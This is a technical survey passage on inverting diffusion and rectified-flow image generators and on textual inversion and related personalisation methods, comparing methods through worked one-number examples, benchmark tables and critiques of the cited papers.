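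Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 100 steps, which requires storing up to 1.65 million numbers, about 100 times as many as in the image latent. Replacing DDIM inversion with their method in pix2pix-zero, at 50 steps, improved LPIPS against the source picture from 0.35 to 0.27, and the edits matched the new text equally well. Each run draws different noise, so one photograph has many exact inversions, and each gives a slightly different edit. Rounding errors can still build up under very strong guidance. At w = 30, an example copy scored below 17 decibels until they recomputed each latent from its noise map before moving on to the next.

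### Solving each step numerically

The remaining option is to keep the sampler unchanged and search for the latent that it would map to z_{t−1}. *On Exact Inversion of DPM Solvers* (2024) does this with gradient descent and similar methods, partly to handle strong guidance. *Precise Diffusion Inversion* (Zuo, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents PreciseInv, a method aimed at models that generate in only a few steps.

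PreciseInv finds the latents one at a time, from the least noisy to the noisiest. It writes each latent as a noisy version of the photograph, √α_t z_0 + √(1−α_t) ε_t, and adjusts ε_t by gradient descent until one sampling step from that latent produces the previous, less noisy one. Optimising the starting noise through all the steps at once would need far more memory, because the program would have to keep the intermediate results of every network call.

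In the one-number example at w = 7.5, the sampling step multiplies x by −1.118 and should produce 1, so the loss is (−1.118x − 1)². Starting from x = 1 with a step size of 0.4, a single gradient update gives −0.894, the correct answer, whereas fixed-point iteration diverged from it. The same principle applies to an image latent, but it takes many updates.

Zuo and colleagues prove two results, assuming that the network's output changes at most L_m times as fast as its input, and the gradient of the loss at most L times as fast. The first is that gradient descent with a step size below 2/L converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point is not always a solution. At w = 3.33, the example's sampling step maps every number to 0, so the loss is 1 everywhere and every point is stationary.

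The second result bounds the reconstruction error by δ/(1 − L_m), where δ reflects the error left at each step. The bound is meaningful only if L_m is below 1. Even without guidance, the ideal prompt prediction in the example has a sensitivity of 1.13, so the bound doesn't cover that simple case. The method may well work where the bound fails, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

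Zuo and colleagues report accurate inversion in as few as two steps. They tested PreciseInv on COCO, on faces photographed in the dark and on cartoons, and found the largest gains over earlier methods for few-step models and for pictures unlike the training data. They attribute these gains to gradient descent being more precise than fixed-point and similar methods. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026), however, found that direct optimisation was clearly best for the first inversion step, from the clean latent, but worked poorly after that, and the paper combines it with fixed-point iteration for the later steps. The findings may differ because the two papers optimise in different ways or because the results depend on the model.

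PreciseInv did less well in an outside comparison of edits. *Inverse-and-Edit* (2025), which trains a network to do the inversion, tested it on PIE-Bench with two few-step models. The edited images had PSNRs of 21.9 and 18.2 and took 3.4 and 9.4 seconds each. The paper argues that an objective that only rewards reproducing the source doesn't reward preserving any of it once the prompt changes. This argument seems right, although the paper is promoting a rival method.

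### Velocity fields and straight paths

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, two more recent image generators, are rectified flow models. Training mixes an image latent and noise along a straight line,

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and teaches the network to predict the velocity of that line, ε − z_0:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|(\epsilon - z_0) - v_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|_2^2$$

To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and takes Euler steps, z_{t−h} = z_t − h v_θ(z_t, t, c). Inversion takes these steps in reverse and, like DDIM inversion, has to use the velocity predicted at the cleaner end of each step. If the path were straight and the speed constant, the velocity would be the same at both ends, and a single step would invert the image exactly.

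Actual paths are not that straight. Many lines from different images and noises cross at the same point, and the network can only predict their average velocity. For a single number with standard normal data, this average is

$$v(x,t) = \frac{2t-1}{t^2+(1-t)^2}\;x$$

A number that starts at 1 shrinks to 0.707 halfway and then returns to 1, even though every training line was straight. One long Euler step from t = 1 sends every starting number to 0, so no method can recover the number it started from. Flow models may need fewer steps than older models, but they still need several.

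*Semantic Image Inversion and Editing using Rectified Stochastic Differential Equations* (Rout, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of path on artificial data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. With 100 Euler steps each way, plain flow inversion missed the original by 0.09 and DDIM inversion by 6.02. These data suit the flow model, which has to do little more than shift everything by 10 at a constant speed. The gap is probably much smaller for images, which are more complicated.

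### RF-Inversion

RF-Inversion, by Rout and colleagues, was the first efficient inversion method for Flux. Null-text inversion doesn't apply to Flux because Flux makes no explicit use of a null embedding. Rout and colleagues also wanted to generate images from rough colour sketches. Accurate inversion isn't enough for this, because inverting a sketch accurately gives noise that leads back to a sketch.

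They therefore draw a random noise array ε and blend two velocities during inversion:

$$(1-\gamma)\,v_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \gamma\,\frac{\epsilon - z_t}{1-t}$$

The first is the model's velocity for an empty prompt. The second heads straight for ε and would arrive exactly at t = 1. (Rout and colleagues derive it from control theory, as the path that gets there with the least total squared speed.) They set γ to 0.5. For editing, they then blend the model's velocity under the new caption c′ with a pull back towards the photograph:

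$$(1-\eta)\,v_\theta(z_t,t,c') + \eta\,\frac{z_t - z_0}{t}$$

With η = 1 throughout, the sampler moves in a straight line to z_0, and the network has no effect. In practice, Rout and colleagues use a strong pull for some of Flux's 28 steps. To change a person's age, they set η to 1 for the first 5 steps and 0 afterwards. During those 5 steps the latent only moves along the line between the noise and the photograph, so the result is much the same as adding the inverted noise to the photograph and sampling from there.

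On the artificial data, setting γ to 0.5 with no pull toward the original during sampling (η = 0) raised the error from 0.09 to 4.78. Setting η to 0.5 as well reduced it to 0.63. The controlled inversion thus loses much of the original, and sampling has to recover it from the photograph.

Rout and colleagues used a face-recognition network to measure the distance between the faces in original portraits and in versions edited with the instruction to add glasses. A lower distance is better.

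| Method | Model | Face distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Inversion | Flux | 0.442 | 39 |
| Adding random noise and denoising | Flux | 0.632 | 24 |
| Null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt | Stable Diffusion | 0.443 | 85 |
| DDIM inversion | Stable Diffusion | 0.709 | 15 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because both methods use the same model. RF-Inversion preserves the face only as well as null-text inversion does, despite using a model about 12 times larger, but it takes less than half the time and needs no optimisation.

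### Uni-Inv

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UniEdit-Flow*, are less sure that straight paths help. They argue that a flow model's errors can build up badly when the estimated velocity is wrong, because its paths never cross and nothing brings a stray latent back. Their inversion method, Uni-Inv, guesses the noisier latent before asking for its velocity. Each step has three parts:

1. Move to the next noise level using the velocity from the previous step. This gives a provisional latent.
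2. Run the network on the provisional latent, labelled with the noisier level, to get a new velocity.
3. Go back to the cleaner latent and take the actual step with the new velocity.

This needs one network call per step, plus one at the start. The provisional latent's error is proportional to h², so the step's error is proportional to h³. Halving the step length cuts the error per step to an eighth, compared with a quarter for plain inversion. Jiao and colleagues prove this for velocities that change smoothly.

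The standard normal example with only 4 steps shows the benefit. The sampler multiplies any starting value by 0.72, so the exact inverse of the original number, 1, is 1/0.72 ≈ 1.389.

| Inversion method | Starting value | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, cleaner label | 0.720 | 0.518 |
| Plain, noisier label | 1.200 | 0.864 |
| Uni-Inv | 1.318 | 0.949 |

Jiao and colleagues found the same order in their own tests on generated images, where they knew the true noise.

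### One-step models

Some models go from noise to image in a single network call. Developers make them by distillation, training a network to do in one step what an older model does in many. Inversion therefore has no series of intermediate steps to run backward.

*SwiftEdit* (2024) trains a second network that predicts the starting noise in one step. This is very fast but needs a large training run for each generator. *Training-Free Image Inversion for One-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces TFinv, which optimises each photograph separately on a one-step model called SD-Turbo. It starts from a 30-step DDIM inversion and adjusts the noise to reduce

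$$\|z_0 - G(z_T, c)\|_2^2 + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(z_T \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

where G is the one-step generator and the second term penalises noise that doesn't look Gaussian. It then freezes the noise and learns three meaningless extra words at the end of the caption, which supply details that the caption leaves out. The paper places them at the end because words at the front distorted the rest of the prompt. In an ablation, one extra word gave a background PSNR of 23.0 and a CLIP similarity of 22.7 in the edited region. Five gave 25.7 and 21.1, so the better copy again came at the cost of a weaker edit.

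The paper compares few-step edits on PIE-Bench:

| Method | Steps | Background PSNR | CLIP similarity, edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFinv | 1 | 24.15 | 21.34 |
| SwiftEdit | 1 | 23.33 | 21.25 |
| Null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt | 4 | 17.79 | 22.57 |
| Edit-friendly DDPM inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt | 4 | 8.92 | 18.50 |

Edit-friendly inversion reproduces a photograph exactly at any number of steps, but its edits here kept almost nothing of the background. Its developers designed it for far more steps than were used here. TFinv still scores about 3 decibels lower than PnP inversion did when Ju and colleagues measured it with 50 steps of Stable Diffusion v1.4.

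TFinv takes about 2 minutes per photograph to run its 600 optimisation steps, after which each edit takes 0.4 seconds. For 50 edits of one photograph, the paper reports a total of 145 seconds, against 6,700 for null-text inversion. The second figure assumes a new inversion for every edit, but null-text inversion can reuse its embeddings. At the 10 seconds per later edit given by Mokady and colleagues, its total would be closer to 620 seconds.

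### Editing without inversion

Someone who only wants an edited picture may not need the starting noise at all. FlowEdit, which Kulikov and colleagues introduced in 2024, begins with the photograph and changes it directly. Let u be the current state of the edited latent, with u = z_0 at the start. At each noise level, FlowEdit draws random noise and mixes it into the photograph to get z_t. It then shifts z_t by the changes made so far, u − z_0, and compares the model's velocities at the two points:

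$$u \leftarrow u - h\,\big[v_\theta(z_t + u - z_0,\, t,\, c') - v_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, c)\big]$$

If the captions and guidance scales are the same, the network predicts two equal velocities, which cancel, so u does not change and the method returns the photograph exactly. With a new caption, only the difference between the velocities changes the picture.

FlowEdit avoids inversion errors, but it produces no starting noise to inspect, blend with another image's noise or use with a different sampler. Its edits also depend on random draws, and it still needs a reasonable number of steps. TFinv tested FlowAlign, a later inversion-free method, with 1, 2 and 4 steps. The background PSNR was about 17.5 each time, and the edits were weak.

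### What brings the image back

PnP inversion would bring the photograph back even if the network's weights were random, and the same test tells the other methods apart.

| Method | What brings the image back | With random weights |
|---|---|---|
| EDICT | Algebra that reverses each pair of steps | Still exact, apart from rounding |
| Edit-friendly DDPM inversion | Stored noise maps | Still exact |
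| RF-Inversion with η = 1 throughout | The photograph, as the sampler's target | Still exact |
| FlowEdit with an unchanged caption | Two equal velocities that cancel | Still exact |
| Plain flow inversion, Uni-Inv | Velocities that change little within a step | Depends on the network |
| PreciseInv, TFinv | A search for inputs that the sampler maps to the image | Depends on the network |

The methods in the first four rows are exact because of their algebra or the values they store, regardless of training. In the last two rows, the accuracy of the reconstruction depends on the network's behaviour. Training can help by making the velocities smoother or the paths straighter, and a one-step generator must be able to produce an image very close to the photograph.

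DDIM inversion can be exact even if the network has learned nothing about pictures. If a network always predicts zero noise, inversion has no error because the prediction is the same at every latent, and sampling from the result recovers any photograph. In Stable Diffusion, the "starting noise" would be the image latent at about 7% of its original strength.

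## Textual inversion: finding a word for a concept

Textual inversion takes three to five images of the same thing, such as a particular teapot, and searches for one word vector that describes what they have in common. The methods described so far instead search for inputs that rebuild a single image. Users can put the learned vector into prompts as a pseudo-word, written S*, as in "an oil painting of S*". Gal and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and most later ways of teaching a model a new subject extend it or compete with it.

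### Training one word vector

Training changes only the vector that the lookup table supplies for S* and keeps all the model's weights fixed. That vector starts as a copy of the one for a word that roughly describes the subject, such as "cat" or "sculpture". Each training step works as follows.

1. Pick one of the photographs at random and encode it as z_0.
2. Pick a prompt template, such as "a photo of a S*" or "a cropped photo of the S*".
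3. Add new noise at a random level and measure the error of the noise prediction, as in ordinary training.
4. Trace the error back through the network and the text encoder to the word vector, and adjust the vector slightly to reduce it.

Written as an objective, with v for the word vector and c(y, v) for the embedding of template y with v in it, this is

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\;\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y,v))\big\|_2^2$$

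The loss is the same as in the model's original training, but only v is optimized. Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two V100 graphics processors. Their settings imply 8 noisy images per step, or 40,000 in total, all made from a handful of photographs.

### A new picture each time

All the photographs share one word vector, whereas DDIM inversion finds starting noise for a single photograph. Both training and generation use new noise, so each run gives a different picture of the subject. That picture has no original to compare it with pixel by pixel, so PSNR is not useful here.

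A version of the one-number example shows that training can match the average of the examples but not their spread. Suppose the word vector is a single number m, and the model's distribution for a prompt containing it has mean m and variance 0.25. With an ideal noise predictor, the loss is lowest when m is the average of the training examples, whatever the noise level. Three "photographs" of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4 therefore give m = 1.1. Sampling without guidance then produces numbers around 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the three originals. Training can only choose among the distributions that the fixed model already offers, and none of them is narrow enough.

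### What one vector captures and loses

Gal and colleagues compared their pseudo-words with captions written by people. They showed people four pictures of each subject and asked them to describe it in up to 12 or up to 30 words, so that an artist could recreate it. Pictures generated from the captions had the subject's most obvious features but missed finer details, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. Pictures generated from the pseudo-words reproduced more of these details.

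The learned words also behaved like words for a kind of thing. For example, a learned bowl could hold food in a new picture. The same training captured an artist's style when it used the template "a painting in the style of S*". Gal and colleagues also learned a replacement for "doctor" from a small, diverse set of pictures, and it produced doctors who varied more in apparent gender and ethnicity. The pictures shown are somewhat better than typical results, since Gal and colleagues usually generated 16 for each prompt and chose the best.

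Gal and colleagues generated 64 pictures from "a photo of S*" and measured their average CLIP similarity to the training images. They also tried prompts such as "a photo of S* on the moon" and "Elmo holding a S*", and compared the results with the text of the prompt, leaving out the pseudo-word. The generated pictures were about as similar to the training images as real photographs from the training set were. This result reflects the limits of the measure more than the accuracy of the pictures, because CLIP responds mainly to what an image shows and is less sensitive to exact shape. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that their method often misses precise shapes while catching the "semantic" essence of a subject.

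*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter test. It measured likeness with DINO, a vision network trained without category labels, which is better at telling apart two objects of the same kind. Real photographs of a subject scored 0.774, but pictures made by textual inversion with Stable Diffusion scored 0.569.

Textual inversion also handles relations between objects poorly. A prompt could combine two pseudo-words, but the model failed to put the two subjects side by side. Gal and colleagues suspect this is because every training picture had a single subject at its centre.

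In the textual inversion experiments, using two or three pseudo-words for one subject gave about the same likeness as using one and made the subject considerably harder to edit. Giving each photograph an extra word of its own, meant to absorb the background, was no improvement either. For a headless sculpture, training sets of 1 to 25 images were compared, and about 5 images gave the best results. Larger sets barely improved the likeness and pushed the learned vector further from those of real words, which made editing worse. A lower learning rate improved editing but reduced the likeness.

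### A vector for each layer or time step

Later methods instead added capacity by varying the vector across the network's layers. *P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023) began with an experiment on Stable Diffusion that gave some cross-attention layers the prompt "red cube" and the others "green lizard". When the low-resolution layers received "green lizard" and the high-resolution layers received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. Swapping the prompts produced a green cube. This suggests that the low-resolution layers mostly determine the object and its shape, the high-resolution layers determine colour, and style depends on both.

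Extended textual inversion, or XTI, uses the same loss but learns a separate vector for each of the 16 cross-attention layers, for a total of 16 × 768 = 12,288 numbers instead of 768. Voynov and colleagues needed 500 training steps instead of 5,000, and about 15 minutes instead of 80. In a user study comparing XTI with ordinary textual inversion, XTI received 76% of the preferences for likeness and 73% for matching the prompt. Users can also mix subjects, for instance by using the vectors for a kitten in the shape layers and those for a patterned cup in the other layers.

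XTI may match prompts better partly because its training is shorter. When Voynov and colleagues stopped ordinary textual inversion after 500 steps, it also matched prompts better, but it reproduced the subject less accurately. XTI improved on both measures, so the extra vectors must account for some of the improvement. Voynov and colleagues concede that XTI still reproduces a subject less accurately than fine-tuning does.

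Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization*, also let the vector change during sampling. With 50 steps and 16 layers, this requires 800 vectors, which would be hard to optimise one by one. Their method, NeTI, instead trains a small network that takes the noise level and the layer and returns the vector. To see what the vectors for each noise level had learned, they applied one level's vectors throughout sampling. Vectors for high noise captured the general structure and colours, and those for lower noise added details such as the pattern on a teapot, but no single level captured everything.

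NeTI can also return a second vector, which bypasses the text encoder. The method adds it to the encoder's output at a fifth of the strength, to supply details that the encoder loses. Bypassing the encoder entirely would speed up training, but the subject would no longer interact with the other words in the prompt.

Alaluf and colleagues asked 35 people to rate pictures from 1 to 5, considering likeness to the subject and fit to the prompt together. Combining the two made sense because a painting that leaves out the subject can still score well on matching the rest of the prompt. The storage figures for the first two methods assume four bytes per number.

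| Method | What it learns | Storage per subject | Training steps | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 1 vector | 3 KB | 5,000 | 2.77 |
| XTI | 16 vectors | 49 KB | 500 | 3.15 |
| NeTI | A network with about 460,000 weights | 2 MB | Up to 1,000 | 3.97 |
| DreamBooth | New weights for the whole noise predictor | Several GB | 500 | 3.71 |

NeTI's lead over DreamBooth is small, and Alaluf and colleagues ran DreamBooth without its standard loss for preserving the model's existing knowledge. Longer training also made NeTI's images more like the photographs but less faithful to the prompt. Between 250 and 1,000 steps, their CLIP similarity to the photographs rose from 0.729 to 0.767, while their similarity to the prompt fell from 0.262 to 0.247. XTI scored 0.722 and 0.255 after 1,000 steps, so NeTI beat it on both measures after 250 steps but only on similarity to the photographs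 after 1,000.

All these methods need a new training run for each subject. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) instead trains a network to predict the word vector from CLIP features, and fine-tunes the diffusion model to work with it. It reports 2 seconds per subject, compared with 2,400 for textual inversion and 1,284 for DreamBooth.

### Why a learned word crowds out the rest of the prompt

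A learned word often works well in "a photo of S*" but badly in a longer prompt. Given a prompt for a learned cat chasing butterflies, the model may draw a good likeness of the cat but no butterflies. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) traces this to cross-attention. The attention for an ordinary word was concentrated on the object it named, but the attention for a learned "dog*" spread over the whole image, leaving little room for anything else.

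Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models*, attribute the learned vector's poor combination with other words to the loss. Because the loss covers the entire photograph, the vector also absorbs the background, which drives it away from the region where ordinary words lie. Words in that region combine easily because the model was trained on many captions that contain them together, but it had no such training with a learned vector outside the region.

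Their remedy has two parts. During training, a second loss pulls the vector towards those of a few related ordinary words, called anchors, such as "cat" and "pet" for a particular cat. This loss gets 95% of the weight, and the usual denoising loss gets 5%. During generation, a small network predicts a box for each of two objects, showing where it would normally appear in the picture. Over the first 10 sampling steps, the method adjusts the latent so that each word's attention falls mostly inside its own box.

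Zhang and colleagues generated 16,000 images from prompts that joined 10 learned subjects to 80 everyday categories with "and". In the table, detection is an object detector's estimate of the probability that the requested objects are present. The other two columns are CLIP similarities.

| Method | Detection | Match with prompt | Match with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.032 | 0.603 | 0.784 |
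| With anchors | 0.121 | 0.645 | 0.762 |
| With attention boxes | 0.116 | 0.631 | 0.749 |
| With both | 0.284 | 0.702 | 0.732 |
| DreamBooth | 0.431 | 0.716 | 0.734 |
| DreamBooth with both | 0.529 | 0.753 | 0.646 |

The remedy makes detection almost nine times as likely, though textual inversion still falls well short of plain DreamBooth. The lower match with the photographs is hard to interpret, because a picture of the cat beside a book should resemble photographs of the cat alone less closely, even if it reproduces the cat perfectly.

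A simpler explanation for the crowding is that learned vectors are far too long. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, found that these vectors often exceed a length of 20, while real word vectors have a length of about 0.4. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise reports a learned vector more than 50 times as long as those of ordinary descriptive words. A vector's meaning seems to lie mostly in its direction. The nearest neighbours of "apple" by angle are "apples", "fruit" and "peach", while the nearest by plain distance are meaningless fragments.

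Length matters because of how the text encoder mixes words. Each of its blocks computes

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + F(\text{Norm}(x))$$

where Norm first rescales the vector to a standard size and F brings in information from the rest of the prompt. The update therefore has roughly the same size however long x is. Suppose it has length 0.4 and is at right angles to x. It turns a vector of length 0.4 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 20 by only about 1 degree, so the long vector passes through almost unchanged. It also swamps the small vector that marks the word's position in the prompt. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to read the position after the first rescaling step. It was right every time for ordinary words and almost never for the learned ones.

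In the trained encoder, the learned vectors turned by an average of 21 degrees per block, compared with 34 degrees for learned vectors of normal length. The difference is real but much smaller than in the calculation above. The argument is also a better explanation of why context has little effect on S* than of why "butterflies" loses its place in the picture, for which the attention maps are more direct evidence.

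Standard settings make it easy for a vector to grow. Zhang and colleagues used an effective learning rate of 0.04. AdamW, the default optimiser for these methods, changes each number in the vector by about the learning rate in its first update. With 768 numbers, this moves the vector a distance of 1.1, nearly three times the length of a real word vector. This may be why lower learning rates and fewer steps make a pseudo-word easier to combine with other words.

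Kim and colleagues fix the vector's length at the average for real words and learn only its direction, with a weak pull towards that of the category word. They report that the resulting images follow prompts better and keep the likeness. Shortening the vector after training worked less well, because the images still showed only part of what the prompt asked for and could lose the likeness. Alaluf and colleagues had found in 2023 that keeping NeTI's vectors at the length of the category word's vector made editing much easier without harming the likeness.

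That result suggests that length, more than background, is the main cause, since it leaves the loss on the background unchanged. The success of Zhang and colleagues' anchors doesn't show which cause matters more, because pulling a vector towards ordinary words also shortens it. Computing the denoising loss only over the subject could separate the two. If the vector still grew to 50 times the normal length and crowded out other words, the background could not be the cause.

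### DreamBooth and words that vanish

DreamBooth keeps the word and changes the model. Ruiz and colleagues label every photograph with a rare word followed by the category, as in "a [V] dog", and then train all layers of the network on these pairs. Fine-tuning on a few pictures can make the model forget what other dogs look like. To prevent this, they first have the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of "a dog", and train on those at the same time. In terms of noise predictions, the loss is

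$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{subject}})\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c_{\text{class}})\big\|_2^2$$

where z′ comes from the generated pictures and λ is usually 1. The second term is the component that Alaluf and colleagues left out. Training takes about 1,000 steps, or 5 minutes on an A100 graphics processor.

With Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth scored 0.668 on the DINO measure of likeness, against 0.569 for textual inversion. Its CLIP similarity to the prompt was 0.305, against 0.255. Users preferred DreamBooth by 68% to 22% for likeness and by 81% to 12% for following the prompt. In the one-number example, changing the weights would let the model produce a narrower distribution around the three photographs, which no choice of m could do.

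*AttnDreamBooth* (2024) shows that DreamBooth can also fail in the opposite way from textual inversion, following the rest of the prompt but leaving the subject out. The paper attributes this to DreamBooth never adjusting the rare word's vector, so the word doesn't combine well with others in a sentence. Training the vector and the network together worked better than either method alone, but the model still tended to leave the subject out. The network learned so much faster that the vector barely changed (its cosine similarity to its starting value was still 0.9997).

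*AttnDreamBooth* therefore trains in stages. It runs textual inversion for just 60 steps at a low learning rate, stopping before the word starts to dominate. It then trains the cross-attention layers, and finally the whole network. Compared with training everything together, this raised the likeness score from 0.702 to 0.726 but lowered the text score slightly, from 0.258 to 0.253. Users still preferred the staged version by 68% to 32%. Their preference probably matters more than the text score here because, as Alaluf and colleagues warned, a method can score well on text even if it sometimes drops the subject.

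### Recovering a prompt and starting noise together

A pseudo-word describes a subject and starting noise fixes a layout, so it makes sense to combine them. In 2022, Gal and colleagues learned a pseudo-word, used it in the caption for DDIM inversion of one photograph, and then changed the prompt while keeping the noise. At guidance scales of 5 to 10, the subject lost its original structure. At lower scales it kept its outline, but the picture did not match the new prompt.

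In *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) recover a prompt in ordinary words instead. In their method, Dualin, an AI model describes the image's content, CLIP picks matching style terms from a fixed list, and a language model combines the description and terms into several candidate prompts. CLIP then selects the candidate closest to the image. A separate stage finds the starting noise by DDIM inversion with the empty prompt. Neither stage uses the other's result, although the paper describes the recovery as joint. The whole process takes about 19 seconds.

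They used images generated from known prompts to test what each part contributes. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and a higher score is better.

| Inputs recovered | CLIP similarity to image | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and noise | 0.928 | 0.371 | 0.643 |
| Prompt only | 0.807 | 0.452 | 0.334 |
| Noise only | 0.739 | 0.263 | 0.680 |

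Using the noise and the prompt together improves every score compared with the prompt alone. Compared with the noise alone, it improves the CLIP similarity but makes the copy worse by both LPIPS and SSIM. Liu and colleagues conclude that noise without a prompt fails catastrophically, but the CLIP similarity they cite for it in the text, 0.263, is the LPIPS value in their table. We would expect the pattern in the table from the mismatch problem, since they invert with the empty prompt and then sample with a different one.

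They also offer a theorem to support editing with the recovered noise. It splits the edited picture into the original, the error of an unprompted round trip, and the change that the new prompt makes:

$$x_0(P) = x_0^* + \Delta_{\text{uncond}} + \Delta_{\text{cond}}(P)$$

Here x_0* is the original's latent and P is the new prompt. The two differences are defined so that the sum always holds, even for noise drawn at random, so it doesn't limit how much of the picture a new prompt changes. The evidence that the layout survives therefore comes from the paper's examples, such as a corgi that becomes a pig in the same pose.

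## Fidelity, editability and typical noise: three tests of an inversion

The corgi could become a pig in the same pose because its starting noise preserved the layout and still let a new prompt change the animal. Reconstruction error doesn't measure whether an image can be edited this way, so researchers use three tests to judge an inversion. Fidelity is how closely the copy matches the original. Editability is how well the picture follows a changed prompt while the rest stays as it was. Typicality is how closely the starting noise resembles a draw from the standard Gaussian, which matters because the model was trained on almost nothing else at the highest noise level.

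An inversion can pass one test and fail another. RF-Inversion with η = 1 throughout returns the photograph exactly, but it does so for any new prompt. Freshly drawn noise is typical and can be edited well with new prompts, but sampling from it with a portrait's caption produces a different face. With the network that always predicts zero, the copy is exact, but the "starting noise" is untypical because it is a faint version of the photograph.

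### A trade-off first found in GANs

Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, studied the conflict between fidelity and editability in StyleGAN, a GAN that turns random input into a code of 512 numbers and feeds that code to all its layers. One code can rarely reproduce a photograph accurately, so many inversion methods use a separate code for each layer and allow any values. This reproduces the photograph more accurately, but StyleGAN was not trained on such combinations. In one example, they generated a car, inverted it into this larger space and got nearly the same picture back, but edits that had worked on the original code warped the car when applied to the inverted one.

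They then compared two encoders, networks that map a photograph to codes. They trained one mainly for accurate copies and the other also to stay close to the codes StyleGAN normally uses. On generated faces with known codes, the first encoder missed the true code by an average distance of 365 and the second by 58. The second made less accurate copies of real faces, with an LPIPS of 0.23 against 0.17. But in a study with 87 participants, 86% found its edited faces more realistic. On cars it won by 82% to 18% with no measurable loss of fidelity, so the trade-off isn't equally steep everywhere. (Participants judged only realism, which says little about whether an edit kept the person's identity.)

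Tov and colleagues credit earlier GAN papers with noticing the trade-off between fidelity and editability. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) found that as optimisation on a single image continued, the copy improved but became harder to edit, possibly because of overfitting.

Gal and colleagues found the same pattern for pseudo-words in 2022. They plotted likeness to the photographs against fit to the prompt. The two extremes were a system that returns the training photographs whatever the prompt and a system that follows the prompt but ignores the subject. Their variants of textual inversion fell along a curve between the two, nearer the prompt end when the learned vector stayed close to real words. Two questionnaires with 600 responses each gave a similar curve. Human-written captions did worse than the pseudo-word on both measures,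 so a poor score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

Inversion of diffusion models can avoid the trade-off, at least for pictures the model generated. Their true starting noise reproduces them exactly, is typical by construction and responds normally to new prompts. A more accurate inversion can therefore improve all three scores, as SkipInv did for fidelity and edits. A photograph may have no typical starting noise that reproduces it exactly, in which case the user has to accept either an inexact reconstruction or less typical noise. *Editable Noise Map Inversion* (2025) describes fixed-point methods as improving reconstruction but offering limited editability.

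### Norm and likelihood

The simplest check of typicality is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) gives the average norm of d independent standard normal numbers as about √(d − ½), which is almost exactly 128 when d = 16,384. The standard deviation is about 0.7 however large d is, so 99% of draws have norms between 126.2 and 129.8. A norm of 125.4 or less, at least 2% below average, occurs about once in 7,000 draws. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023) rescaled starting noise for Stable Diffusion and found that image quality fell as the norm moved away from 128 in either direction.

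Gaussian log-likelihood sounds like a more thorough test, but it depends on nothing except the norm:

$$\log p(z) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{\|z\|^2}{2}$$

An array of zeros has a log-likelihood of −15,056 under a standard Gaussian, far above the −23,248 of a typical draw. Mokady and colleagues found a value of roughly −22,800 after unguided inversion, which corresponds to a norm of about 124.4, five standard deviations below that of a typical draw.

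### Why a correct norm is not enough

An array in which every entry is 1 has a norm of exactly 128. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) gave constant arrays, scaled to the most likely norm, to a version of Stable Diffusion and to a flow model. Neither model produced a sensible picture from them, though both worked normally with random noise rescaled to the same norm. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) also reports very poor Stable Diffusion images from random arrays that had the right norm but skewed or heavy-tailed values.

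So the values need to follow a bell curve, which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can check. The test finds the largest gap between the observed and expected proportions of values below any threshold, and gives the probability (p-value) of a gap at least that large in genuine noise. Bodin and colleagues applied it to 200 inverted ImageNet photographs. With few inversion steps, most p-values were below 10⁻⁵⁰. They rose as the copies improved, but many accurate copies still came from noise with extremely low p-values.

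Bodin and colleagues blended pairs of photographs by mixing their starting noise. Some blends were poor even when both photographs had been reproduced accurately, and also requiring a p-value above 0.001 removed many of these poor blends. A tiny p-value doesn't necessarily mean serious damage, because the noise contains so many numbers that the test can detect very slight departures from a bell curve.

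A noise array can have the right values in the wrong places. Sorting a genuine draw from smallest to largest turns it into a smooth ramp without changing its norm, likelihood or Kolmogorov–Smirnov result.

| Array of 16,384 numbers | Norm | Log-likelihood | Values follow a bell curve | Neighbours independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine draw | About 128 | About −23,248 | Yes | Yes |
| All zeros | 0 | −15,056 | No | No |
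| All ones | 128 | −23,248 | No | No |
| Genuine draw, sorted | About 128 | About −23,248 | Yes | No |

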